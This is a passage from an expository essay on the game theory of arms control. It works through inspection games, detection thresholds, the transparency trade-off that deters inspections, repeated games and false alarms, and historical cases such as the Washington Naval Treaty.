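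The requirement is always below 100 per cent if both sides prefer restraint to a race, but it can come close. If a secret advance would be worth 10 instead of 3.2, the requirement rises to 83 per cent. If the advance is still worth 3.2 but restraint is worth only 1.2, barely more than the race, the requirement rises to 91 per cent.

The threat to resume the race also has to be credible. A country that catches its rival cheating can restart its own programme and get 1.0, or keep waiting and get 0.6, so it restarts. If R were 0.5, it would do better to wait. The rival would know this and could cheat without fear of a response, however good the inspectors were.

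Governments may also hesitate for political reasons. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the United States is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 INF Treaty, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019. With Gan's payoffs, if a government responds to only half the violations it finds, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating doubles to 64 per cent. If it responds to fewer than about a third, even perfect inspection will not deter cheating.

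Inspections can deter a country from cheating even if cheating would probably succeed. At the 32 per cent threshold, a country that cheats still has a 68 per cent chance of going undetected. This doesn't matter if every country has the payoffs the treaty's designers assumed. But payoffs are private, and a country that values a secret advance at 5 instead of 3.2 will cheat unless the chance of detection is at least 62.5 per cent.

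Ensuring that cheating rarely succeeds is much more expensive. In Gan's model, inspectors find evidence of cheating at random, at a rate that depends on how much monitoring the parties pay for. If the other side can still respond to a breakout found within 12 months, inspectors who take 31 months on average to find a violation have a 32 per cent chance of finding it in time. Reducing a cheat's chance of success to 5 per cent means finding violations in four months on average, which takes about eight times as much monitoring.

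### Inspectors and cheats

So far, the chance of detection has been a fixed number, but in practice it depends on when and where inspectors look, which a cheat will try to anticipate. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes how mathematicians model this as a game between an inspector and an inspected party that may have an interest in breaking the rules.

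*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with tickets on public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for not having one is €60, and checking a passenger costs €1.50. If inspectors checked everyone, everyone would pay and the checks would waste money, but if they checked nobody, nobody would pay, so in equilibrium both sides randomise. Inspectors check 5 per cent of passengers, which makes the expected fine equal to the fare, and 2.5 per cent of passengers travel without a ticket, which makes the expected income from a check equal to its cost. A higher fare would lead to more checks but no more fare-dodging, because each side's behaviour adjusts to the other side's incentives.

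In the model, fines exactly cover the cost of inspection. In Munich in 1997, they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them.

If inspecting a country costs nothing and never produces a false alarm, the inspector has no reason to skip an inspection, and Avenhaus arrives at the same detection threshold as above. But if false alarms can happen and harm both sides, full compliance is not an equilibrium. When the country is certain to comply, an inspection can only do harm, so the inspector will stop inspecting, which gives the country a reason to cheat.

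The inspector can solve this problem by publicly committing to a procedure, including how sensitive its tests will be, and following it even when everyone seems to be complying. Compliance then becomes an equilibrium. This is one reason to write inspections into a treaty instead of letting each government decide whether inspections are still worthwhile.

How soon an inspection finds a violation matters as much as whether it finds one. In a model by Avenhaus and Morton Canty, a thorough inspection at the end of each year is sure to find any violation, but the country gains more the longer a violation goes undetected. The inspector can make one extra visit during the year, which is sure to find any violation already under way. If the country can see when the visit happens, the best time for it is the middle of the year, and a violation can go undetected for six months. If the country must plan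 its violation without knowing when the visit will be, the inspector does better to choose a random date in the first seven and a half months, which reduces the average time to detection to 4.4 months.

A short average delay may not be enough if there is little time to respond. *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the longest acceptable delay the "critical time". If it is five months, a visit in the middle of the year will not deter a violation, because a country can start cheating the next day, six months before the next inspection. Suppose the inspector instead tosses a coin to choose between visiting at the end of month 5 and the end of month 7. Any violation planned in advance then has at least a 50 per cent chance of being discovered within five months, which is enough to deter it with Gan's payoffs. But a country that sees the inspectors leave after month 5 knows that it has seven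 months until the next inspection. Two visits, at the ends of months 4 and 8, would solve the problem without surprise.

### When inspection is dangerous

Even if more inspections can always make cheating unattractive, states don't always agree to them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the fear of secret cheating cannot explain this by itself, because a state can let inspectors in to prove that it is complying. A state may still refuse inspections because the inspectors could also learn how to defeat it.

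In one model, state A monitors state B and makes offers to it in a dispute. In each period, B can invest k to try to acquire new weapons, and succeeds with probability λ. A detects a failed attempt with probability τ, which is higher if B admits inspectors. Without a deal, B tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or responds with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. B's arming and A's responses are wasteful, so a deal that avoids them creates a surplus, which A can use to reward B for not arming.

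Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, B will comply if the expected loss of this reward is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × (surplus from the deal) ≥ λ × (gain from new weapons) − k.

The first bracket is the chance that A finds out, either because B's attempt succeeds and the new weapons become known, or because A detects a failed attempt. Suppose the surplus is 2, the gain from new weapons is 8 and k is 0.3. A then has to detect at least 17 per cent of failed attempts if B's chance of success in each period is 10 per cent, and at least 56 per cent if it is 20 per cent.

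If satellites and spies can meet this requirement, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise, B must open its territory to inspectors, which may improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race. A will honour the deal only if that is better than exploiting what it has learned. B must also prefer the deal to expelling the inspectors and arming openly. Coe and Vaynman therefore derive a second condition, that the combined value of these two alternatives must not exceed the total value of peace. This limits how much B can safely reveal. If the limit is lower than the monitoring needed to deter cheating, no deal is possible.

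The severity of this trade-off depends on what the agreement restricts and which state is being inspected. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, so inspectors can monitor the production of nuclear material without visiting every site. Building a bomb from that material is a small operation that could be done at many military bases and look like ordinary explosives testing. A state with a free press and civilian-owned factories also has less to lose from inspections than one that keeps most facts about its army and economy secret.

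Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing except whether B was complying. With perfect monitoring, A would be no worse off than without a deal, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly, and both would save money as long as B complied. This assumes that A can respond as quickly under the deal as it could without one. If A closes its weapons laboratories while the deal is in force, it may discover a breakout immediately and still respond too late.

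### Iraq, battleships and satellites

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on American relations with Iraq from 1990 to 2003, arms talks between the world wars, and the Cold War.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed inspectors who might have confirmed this. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes, also protected Saddam. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with his security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

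Coe and Vaynman reject the view that Saddam was deliberately ambiguous, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model. They cite research by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence that Iraq was trying to deter Iran through ambiguity and ample evidence against it. They conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. For war to have been avoided, Washington would also have had to leave Saddam in power once it was sure he had no such weapons, although removing him had been official American policy since 1998.

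Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit their large warships without providing for inspections. Since battleships were slow to build and hard to hide, spies and newspapers could keep track of them. The powers failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to military ones, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly. Inspections might have worked, since the Allies had monitored German disarmament closely after the First World War. But Britain feared that inspectors would discover its shortage of military supplies, which a First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

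Coe and Vaynman compare two Cold War cases, a failed American proposal in 1964 to freeze missile numbers and the SALT I agreement of 1972. They attribute the different outcomes mainly to spy satellites. The freeze would have required inspections of missile production, which neither side really wanted at home. Satellites could detect launchers but not the missiles inside them, so SALT I limited silos and submarines. But the balance of weapons had also changed by 1972. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which gave it another reason to refuse.

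The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman infer that the trade-off caused a substantial share of all failures to control arms. But that figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. A stronger test would be to rate the severity of the trade-off in many negotiations before looking at whether they succeeded.

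Other scholars put more weight on what governments want from arms control. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments have sought disarmament, stability and military advantage, often all at once. Cameron (2020) sees Cold War arms control in *What History Can Teach* partly as a way for the superpowers to preserve their joint dominance and avoid war. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible.

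This reply is less convincing if a government wants a race because it expects the cost to break its rival. For that government, R is greater than C, and no amount of inspection makes restraint attractive. Weisiger (2024) makes the related point in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that before asking how to enforce an agreement, one has to ask whether the adversaries will negotiate at all.

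### Technologies with civilian uses

Interwar aircraft were hard to limit because the same factories served airlines and air forces. Vaynman later developed this point with Tristan Volpe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They argue that a technology with both civilian and military uses can still be controlled, depending on how easily an outsider can distinguish the two uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. If the technology is used everywhere, that access exposes more secrets. Agreements are hardest to reach when both are true.

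In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on rivalry over advanced AI, Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise conclude that verification has succeeded where a weapon was easy to distinguish from civilian technology and was not integrated into the economy.

These properties depend partly on what negotiators choose to limit. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would not have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but the economic cost might have been far too high. SALT I achieved something similar at lower cost by limiting silos instead of missiles. Classifying a technology as easy or hard to verify after the negotiations are over can therefore be misleading, since it may look easy only because someone found a clever way to monitor it.

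### Missile inspections and the germ-weapons ban

The INF Treaty is an example of such a solution. The intermediate-range missiles it banned had mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites. In the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit sensitive American sites. Critics called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect even a breakfast cereal factory.

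The two sides settled for much less access. The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers proposed an X-ray sensor at the factory exit to measure the second stage without opening the missile's container. The Soviets still complained later that its images showed several centimetres more of the missile than the treaty allowed.

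Coe and Vaynman also report that political leaders in Moscow came to believe the army was resisting inspections mainly to hide its own disorganisation, and that inspections would embarrass the generals without weakening the country much. This fits the theory, but it also shows that the severity of the trade-off depends partly on political judgement. A new leader who wants an agreement may see the same inspections as much less dangerous.

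The START treaties used similar compromises for long-range nuclear weapons. According to Gan, a 1989 American assessment of START verification distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a country that shuts out inspectors before it starts arming gives its rival immediate warning, whereas secret cheating might go undetected for some time.

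The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviets secretly expanded their biological weapons programme after signing the treaty, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. When the chance of detection is close to zero, the detection condition holds only for countries that would gain nothing by cheating.

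Biological weapons are especially hard to inspect for. A small laboratory can produce them, and the same equipment can make vaccines. Defensive research also requires work with dangerous germs, and a government may not want to reveal which ones it can protect its soldiers against. According to a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, which Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own defensive research, even though it had discovered the enormous Soviet programme.

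## Agreements held together by the threat of a resumed race

If a government is caught cheating on an arms agreement, the other side may go back to building up its own weapons for years. Game theorists study this threat with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can base each decision on what happened before.

### Why slow detection works like impatience

Suppose two countries play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T, C, R and S in every period instead of once. Each does not arm until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then arms forever. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a country places on the next period relative to this one, so a payoff t periods away counts for δᵗ of its value.

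A country that complies gets C in every period, which is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. If cheating goes unanswered for k periods, a cheat gets T for k periods and R from then on, which is worth

[(1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏR] / (1 − δ).

Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when

δᵏ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The right-hand side is also the minimum chance of timely detection in the one-shot case. With Gan's payoffs it is 0.32, which gives these minimum discount factors:

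| Periods before the other side responds | Lowest discount factor that deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

Slow detection makes a patient government behave like an impatient one. A country with a discount factor of 0.9 that can cheat for 12 periods before facing a response will cheat, and so will a country with a discount factor of 0.28 that faces a response after one period. Their incentives are the same because 0.9 to the power 12 is about 0.28.

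*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) derives the equivalent condition for continuous time. It depends on the discount rate multiplied by the time the other side needs to detect and answer a violation, so halving the delay has the same effect as halving the discount rate. With Gan's payoffs, a government that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year would comply even if a response took eleven years. At 50 per cent a year, the limit is a little over two years. A leader who expects to lose office in about two years, and does not care what happens afterwards, might discount the future that steeply.

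Caring about the future can also delay an agreement. In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over two deals, each holding out for the one it prefers, and then have to enforce the deal they choose. The more a state values the future, the more it gains by holding out for better terms that will last. Suppose restraint is worth 1 a year in total, one deal splits this 60–40 and the other 40–60, and each side loses 0.5 a year until they agree. If they don't settle immediately, they wait an average of 1.1 years at a discount rate of 10 per cent and 2.2 years at 5 per cent.

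### False alarms

So far we have assumed that neither side mistakes an innocent act for cheating. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson 1985) lists several reasons why states might misjudge each other, including poor intelligence, ambiguous evidence and leaders' imperfect control over their own side. If such errors can trigger a race, the two sides have to decide how long it should last.

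Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat each year, but a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm when both sides comply. After any alarm, both sides race for a fixed number of years and then return to restraint. With Gan's payoffs, cheating brings an immediate gain of 0.7. A one-year race is too short to deter cheating, because a cheat loses only about 0.58 from it on average. A two-year race raises that loss to 1.06 and deters cheating, but false alarms would keep the two sides racing 9 per cent of the time. If they raced for ten years after each alarm, they would spend a third of their time racing, even if neither ever cheated. If they never returned to restraint, the agreement would probably collapse within 14 years.

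More frequent false alarms require longer races:

| Yearly chance of a false alarm | Shortest race that deters cheating | Share of years spent racing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 years | 2% |
| 5% | 2 years | 9% |
| 20% | 3 years | 38% |
| 30% | 19 years | 85% |

Above about 31 per cent, even the threat of a permanent race does not deter cheating, because a country that complies is so likely to face a race anyway that it has too little to lose.

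States also face this problem when they try to slow a race without a treaty. Downs and Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, define tacit bargaining as an attempt to influence another state's choices through actions instead of diplomatic exchanges. They cite Richard Garwin's 1985 proposal for the United States to temporarily halve its nuclear forces. The United States would send half its submarines to the Antarctic, bury half its Minuteman missile silos under 20 metres of earth and mothball half its bombers. If the Soviet Union followed within six weeks, the cuts would become permanent.

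The state that makes such a gesture must interpret its rival's response. Downs and Rocke simulated a race in which the rival might match each change, keep building regardless, or practise "cautious reciprocity", answering a cut with a smaller one. If states A and B have each been adding 6 units of arms a turn and A cuts this to 4, a cautious B cuts to 5. A may have trouble distinguishing this from a refusal to cooperate, especially if it tends to overestimate B's weapons.

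A rival that matches every cut can still appear hostile. Suppose each side overestimates the other's building by 20 per cent and matches its estimate. When A cuts from 6 to 4, B sees 4.8 and builds that many. A then sees about 5.8 and builds that many, and B responds with 6.9, more than the 6 A started from. Downs and Rocke included a bias of this kind in their simulation. They note that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible, but that assuming a smaller one would be historically naive.

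### When neither side knows what the other saw

Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three problems that can look alike to an outside observer. Mistrust is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities. Misperception is a mistaken or incomplete view of the rival's actions. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen or how much it trusts you.

They study these problems in a repeated stag hunt in which the players take turns to move first, and the second player may misread a peaceful move as hostile. With the payoffs from their earlier example, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a player is a bad type, who is always aggressive, and a 1 per cent chance of misreading a peaceful move. If B misreads A's peaceful first move, its estimate of the chance that A is bad rises from 5 to 84 per cent, so B becomes aggressive.

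If A knows about the mistake, it can excuse B's aggression and stay peaceful until B reads a move correctly, so two normal players will eventually settle into peace. If A doesn't know, B's aggression raises A's estimate of the chance that B is bad to 73 per cent, and A becomes aggressive too. Since both now act as bad types would, neither learns anything more about the other, and the conflict never ends.

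If players remember only the other side's last opening move, conflicts do end, because the players realise that an old conflict may have started by mistake. They try peace again every six periods when the chance of misreading is 1 per cent, but wait 55 periods when it is 0.1 per cent, because a hostile signal is then much stronger evidence of a bad type. Making mistakes ten times rarer therefore cuts the share of time that normal players spend in conflict only from 3.4 to 2.8 per cent.

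The players in this model care only about the current period, so they fight because of what they infer about each other, not to punish cheating. More patient players might risk a peaceful move to find out whether the other side was normal. Still, the model shows why it helps to tell a suspected party what its rival thinks it has seen. The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972, where each could ask the other to explain activities that looked like violations of their arms agreements.

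Noise also causes trouble when one side is tempted to attack. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse a game in which an attacker would gain from an unanswered attack and a defender wants to retaliate only against a real one. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side and open conflict 0. An unanswered attack gives the attacker 1.5 and the defender −1, while mistaken retaliation gives the innocent party −1 and the defender 0.5. If the chance of a false alarm rises from 5 to 20 per cent, the chance of an attack rises from 2.4 to 9.1 per cent, and the chance that the defender answers an alarm rises from 36 to 45 per cent. An alarm is now weaker evidence of an attack, so attacks must become more common before the defender will retaliate. Because restraint now leads to mistaken retaliation more often, the defender must also answer alarms more often to keep attacking from being the better choice.

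### Repeating the game with a hidden aggressor

In *Arms Races and War*, Balsgaard (2016) finds an equilibrium in which a longer future reduces fear of an aggressive rival. A longer future could also increase that fear, since a country that falls behind may suffer for longer. He repeats Baliga and Sjöström's game indefinitely, and after every period each country sees whether the other built nuclear weapons. Once either has built them, both build from then on, unless a country's costs of building are so high that it would rather be left behind.

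In the earlier example, with costs uniform between 0 and 2, d = 1.5 and µ = 0.05, 9 per cent of types arm when the countries play once. When they play repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.9, Balsgaard's formula gives a cutoff of 0.018, so fewer than 1 per cent arm. Most of the types that would arm against a peaceful rival in a single round do not arm in the repeated game, because a brief lead is not worth a permanent race. A higher discount factor reduces arming further.

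In the repeated game, however, leaders who would never arm make the race more likely. Suppose d falls to 1, so that half of all types never arm instead of a quarter. The share of types that arm drops from 9 to 5 per cent in a single round, but rises from 0.9 to 1.5 per cent in the repeated game. A smaller loss from being left behind would by itself discourage arming, so the increase comes from the larger number of rivals who will not retaliate. A pacifist leader can still deter an aggressive one as long as the aggressor doesn't know the leader is a pacifist. Balsgaard therefore warns governments against promising unconditionally to forgo nuclear weapons.

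The same strategies work in the example where costs run only from 0 to 1 and a race is certain if the game is played once. With d = 1.5, µ = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which only types with costs below about 0.006 arm, and the probability that neither side ever arms is almost 99 per cent. The race in the 2004 model is therefore certain only because the players move just once. Everyone arming in every period is still an equilibrium, so repetition makes peace possible but does not guarantee it.

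Balsgaard assumes that each country sees the other's past arming immediately and accurately. His equilibrium requires a discount factor above 0.5. If a secret programme can go unanswered for seven periods, a country with a factor of 0.9 behaves roughly as if its factor were 0.48, which is too low to sustain the equilibrium.

Balsgaard offers the model as an explanation for the small number of nuclear powers. Forecasters in the 1960s expected 15 to 25 by the end of the 1970s, but there were only nine in 2015. Fear of starting a regional race may well have contributed, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American promises to defend allies could also have done so, and the count alone cannot show which mattered most.

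### Weapons that outlast the violation

In his later paper on arming, Fearon objects that standard repeated prisoner's dilemmas leave out two basic features of arms races: weapons accumulate from one period to the next, and a state can use them to attack.

In the condition derived above, a player that is caught cheating after k periods gets R, just as if it had never gained a head start. That is why the condition could be met even with an eleven-year delay. Suppose instead that the cheating player keeps part of its lead, so that the resumed race is worth 1.8 to it rather than 1.0. With a four-period delay, the discount factor needed to deter cheating rises from 0.75 to 0.84. If the lead makes the resumed race worth more than 2.5, the payoff from restraint, no amount of patience will deter cheating.

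A state that cheats and gets far enough ahead can also conquer its rival, which can then no longer retaliate. In Fearon's model, peace depends on neither side being able to win a war after one round of building that the other doesn't match. The threat of a resumed race therefore works best for weapons that take a long time to build and give little advantage until they are finished.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

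Battleships were weapons of this kind. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had expensive plans to build more of them. In February 1922, these three countries, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited the total tonnage of their largest warships:

| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons |
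| **Britain** | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons |
| **Japan** | 315,000 tons | 81,000 tons |
| **France** | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons |
| **Italy** | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons |

The powers also scrapped many ships and, with a few exceptions, agreed to start no new battleships for ten years. Even without inspectors, if one country started an illegal battleship, the others could expect to respond before it was ready. A country had to give two years' notice to leave, and could not leave before the end of 1936.

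Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American battleship tonnage. American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic telegrams, so the American delegation knew that Japan would accept 60. In return for the lower figure, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan.

Such compensation may matter because, in Fearon's model, an unequal deal is harder to enforce when two states would lose equally from a breakdown. The side with the smaller share has more to gain by cheating. If cheating is worth 1.5 a year, a breakdown costs each side 0.5 and the discount rate is 10 per cent, an equal split can survive a delay in detection of almost seven years, but a 70–30 split can survive only about five. However, tonnage does not directly measure benefit, and the limits on bases made the treaty less unequal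 than its ratios suggest.

The treaty put no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Cruisers could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry eight-inch guns, and the navies soon competed to build ships up to those limits. Britain and Australia built 13 cruisers of the County class alone, and the US Congress authorised 15 heavy cruisers in 1929. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this competition. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set quotas for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept them. Cruisers were much cheaper than battleships, so the Washington treaty probably reduced spending even though it shifted the race to cruisers.

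In Japan, many naval officers resented both the Washington ratio and the London quotas. In November 1930, a nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had supported the London treaty. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and walked out of new talks in January 1936 after the other powers refused it parity. The treaty expired at the end of that year. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. Its planners hoped that the United States would be slow to build a comparable ship, because it would be too wide for the Panama Canal.

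The treaty ended because Japan's government had come to prefer a race to the agreed ratio, so the threat of a race no longer deterred it. Until 1934, the United States had also built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, which made that threat less convincing. Some countries had secretly exceeded the tonnage limits on individual ships, but this did not end the treaty.

Downs and colleagues reproduce a list by the political scientist Samuel Huntington that includes the American–Japanese race of 1916–22 among those that did not end in war. The race that followed the treaty ended in war. In 1940, Congress authorised an expansion of the US Navy by about 70 per cent, which Japan could not match. Japan attacked in December 1941, before most of the new ships were ready.

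## Bargaining over terms when power is shifting

Japan left the Washington treaty because its government no longer liked the terms it had accepted in 1922. According to the Coase argument, when terms stop suiting one side, rivals can in principle renegotiate instead of racing or fighting. Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B, so both do better with any settlement that gives A between 48 and 68 per cent of the territory.

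The rivals may still fail to settle if one of them hides what it would accept, if they can't divide or hand over the thing they want, or if neither can trust the other to honour the settlement later.

### Demands that may be bluffs

Brito and Intriligator showed in 1985 how private information can lead rational leaders into war. Baliga and Sjöström analyze a version in which a poor country, North, may threaten a rich one, South. Each country first divides its resources between guns and butter, and then sees the other's choice. South then offers North some butter, and North either accepts or goes to war. Each side's chance of winning is its share of all the guns, and the winner takes all the butter.

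Suppose North has resources of 1 and South has 8, and that a war would cost North 0.5 and South 2. In equilibrium, North spends everything on guns, while South buys 2 units of guns and keeps 6 of butter. North has a third of the guns, so its payoff from war is 6/3 − 0.5 = 1.5. If South knows this, it pays North 1.5 and avoids war, but the two countries have still spent 3 units on guns.

Now suppose there is only a 20 per cent chance that North is this tough. Otherwise it is weak, meaning that war would do it so much damage that it would never start one. A weak North can make butter and get 1, or it can arm and hope that South pays. In equilibrium, a weak North bluffs by arming 42 per cent of the time, and South pays an armed North two times in three. When South refuses, a weak North backs down but a tough one attacks, so the chance of war is about 7 per cent. If South's resources rise from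 8 to 15, South buys more guns and pays less often, and the chance of war rises to 12 per cent.

A different negotiating procedure might not help. Suppose both kinds of North are already armed. To rule out war, South would have to give both the same amount, because each would imitate whichever got more. That amount would have to be at least 1.5 to satisfy a tough North. But South's average loss from a war would be 4, counting the butter it might lose, so it would rather accept a 20 per cent risk of war, an expected loss of only 0.8.

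In this model, there would be no war if South knew North's type. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) objects that explanations based on such uncertainty fit some wars badly. In the 1930s, Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted. It went to war after becoming more certain of his aims and concluding that it could not accommodate them.

### Holding out for better terms

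Private information can also delay an agreement without causing a war. In one version of Fearon's 1998 model, two states hold out for different deals. Both want the same annual benefit of 1, and each loses between 1 and 2 a year until they agree. Each knows only its own loss. The state that loses less holds out longer and gets its preferred deal. It can't get that deal sooner by announcing that it can wait, because the other state would say the same.

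In this version, the average delay is about 0.31 divided by the discount rate, or about three years at 10 per cent a year and six years at 5 per cent. Fearon's figure of 1.08 divided by the discount rate is the average time at which the more stubborn state would have given in, but the talks end as soon as either state does. If the benefits of cooperation are short-lived, the states have less to gain by holding out, so they tend to agree sooner.

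Fearon allows only two possible deals. If the states could also choose a compromise between the two, they might agree sooner, but it is unclear from bargaining theory whether a longer future would still delay agreement.

In the model, states that expect a deal to collapse have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms. Historians who study only serious negotiations will therefore find many disputes over terms and few over cheating, and may underestimate how often fear of cheating kept negotiations from starting.

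### When the stronger side expects to weaken

Some things are hard to divide. A and B might be unable to split a disputed sacred site 60–40, but Powell points out that they could draw lots, with a 60 per cent chance for A. The draw would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is better for both than war. The difficulty is that the loser could reject the result and fight anyway. Other assets can't change hands peacefully at all. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of a country whose wealth lies in its engineers' skills. It could promise a rival part of its future output, but no court would enforce the promise, and foreign banks would hesitate to lend it the money for the same reason.

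The inability to make binding promises matters most when power is shifting. Suppose two states divide benefits worth 1 in each period. One state is declining. It would win a war with probability p now, but only p′ from the next period on. The winner gets all the benefits starting in the period of the war, and war has a one-time cost of k for each side. With a discount factor of δ, fighting now is worth p/(1 − δ) − k to the declining state.

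If it waits, it can receive at most 1 in this period. Assume that the rising state will later concede only the minimum needed to prevent war, which is what the declining state could then get by fighting. The declining state therefore fights now, even if its rival offers it everything today, when

p/(1 − δ) − k > 1 + δ[p′/(1 − δ) − k].

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

p − δp′ > (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)²k.

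With δ = 0.9, k = 1 and p = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.11, and the outcome depends on how far the declining state's chance of winning falls:

| Chance of winning next period | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **55%** | 5.00 | 5.05 | Peace |
| **40%** | 5.00 | 3.70 | War |

In the second row, both states would be better off with a permanent 55–45 split in favour of the declining state than with war. The split would be worth 5.5 to the declining state and 4.5 to the rising one, compared with 5 and 3 from war. But after one period, the rising state could cut its rival's share to 30 per cent, and the rival would accept because war would give it no more. The declining state expects this and fights, even though neither side has private information.

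This result depends on the rising state having the upper hand in later bargaining. If the declining state could instead keep everything except what the rising state would get from war, waiting would be worth 5.5, and a fall in the declining state's chance of winning to 40 per cent would not cause war. War would be certain only if that chance fell below about 34 per cent. Powell's general condition for war is based on this more generous assumption about what the declining state can get later, so any shift that meets it causes war however the later bargaining goes.

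Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works the same way. Suppose two equal states would each win 65 per cent of the wars they started, and war would again destroy a fifth of what they were fighting over. Attacking is worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 to each, and no division can give both of them 52 per cent. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, and that chance suddenly shifts power to the rival.

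Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, criticize these models for predicting that rising states will avoid starting wars because they gain by waiting. They cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that went to war. Whether these cases contradict the models depends partly on the time scale. Japan could have been rising over several decades and still have expected to be weaker at sea once the American ships ordered in 1940 were ready. But if historians can choose the time scale after the event, they can make the theory fit almost any war.

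### Building weapons before bargaining

The terms each side can demand also depend on the weapons it would build without an agreement. In the richer version of Fearon's arming model, extra weapons raise the chance of winning a war instead of guaranteeing victory. With his illustrative numbers, a state will build one more unit and attack if the unit would raise its chance of winning above about 59 per cent and its rival doesn't respond.

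If a state with four units of weapons beats a state with three in 57 per cent of wars, three units each is a stable level. If weapons are more decisive, so that four units beat three in 64 per cent of wars, stability requires six units each. Reaching six costs so much that two unarmed states would rather fight immediately. If they already had four units each, they would build up to six and keep the peace.

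Both states could save money by agreeing to stop at four units each. But one of them could then secretly build a fifth, raise its chance of winning to 61 per cent and attack. If its rival could detect and respond to a violation of half a unit, that chance would be only 56 per cent and the agreement could hold. Lower limits therefore require faster detection, or weapons that give less advantage to a side that is slightly ahead.

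The cost of staying armed can also lead to war. Powell quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. Eisenhower feared that this cost would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the country might have to consider attacking at the best moment. An agreement that makes deterrence cheaper reduces the temptation to attack, even if it doesn't make the rivals trust each other.

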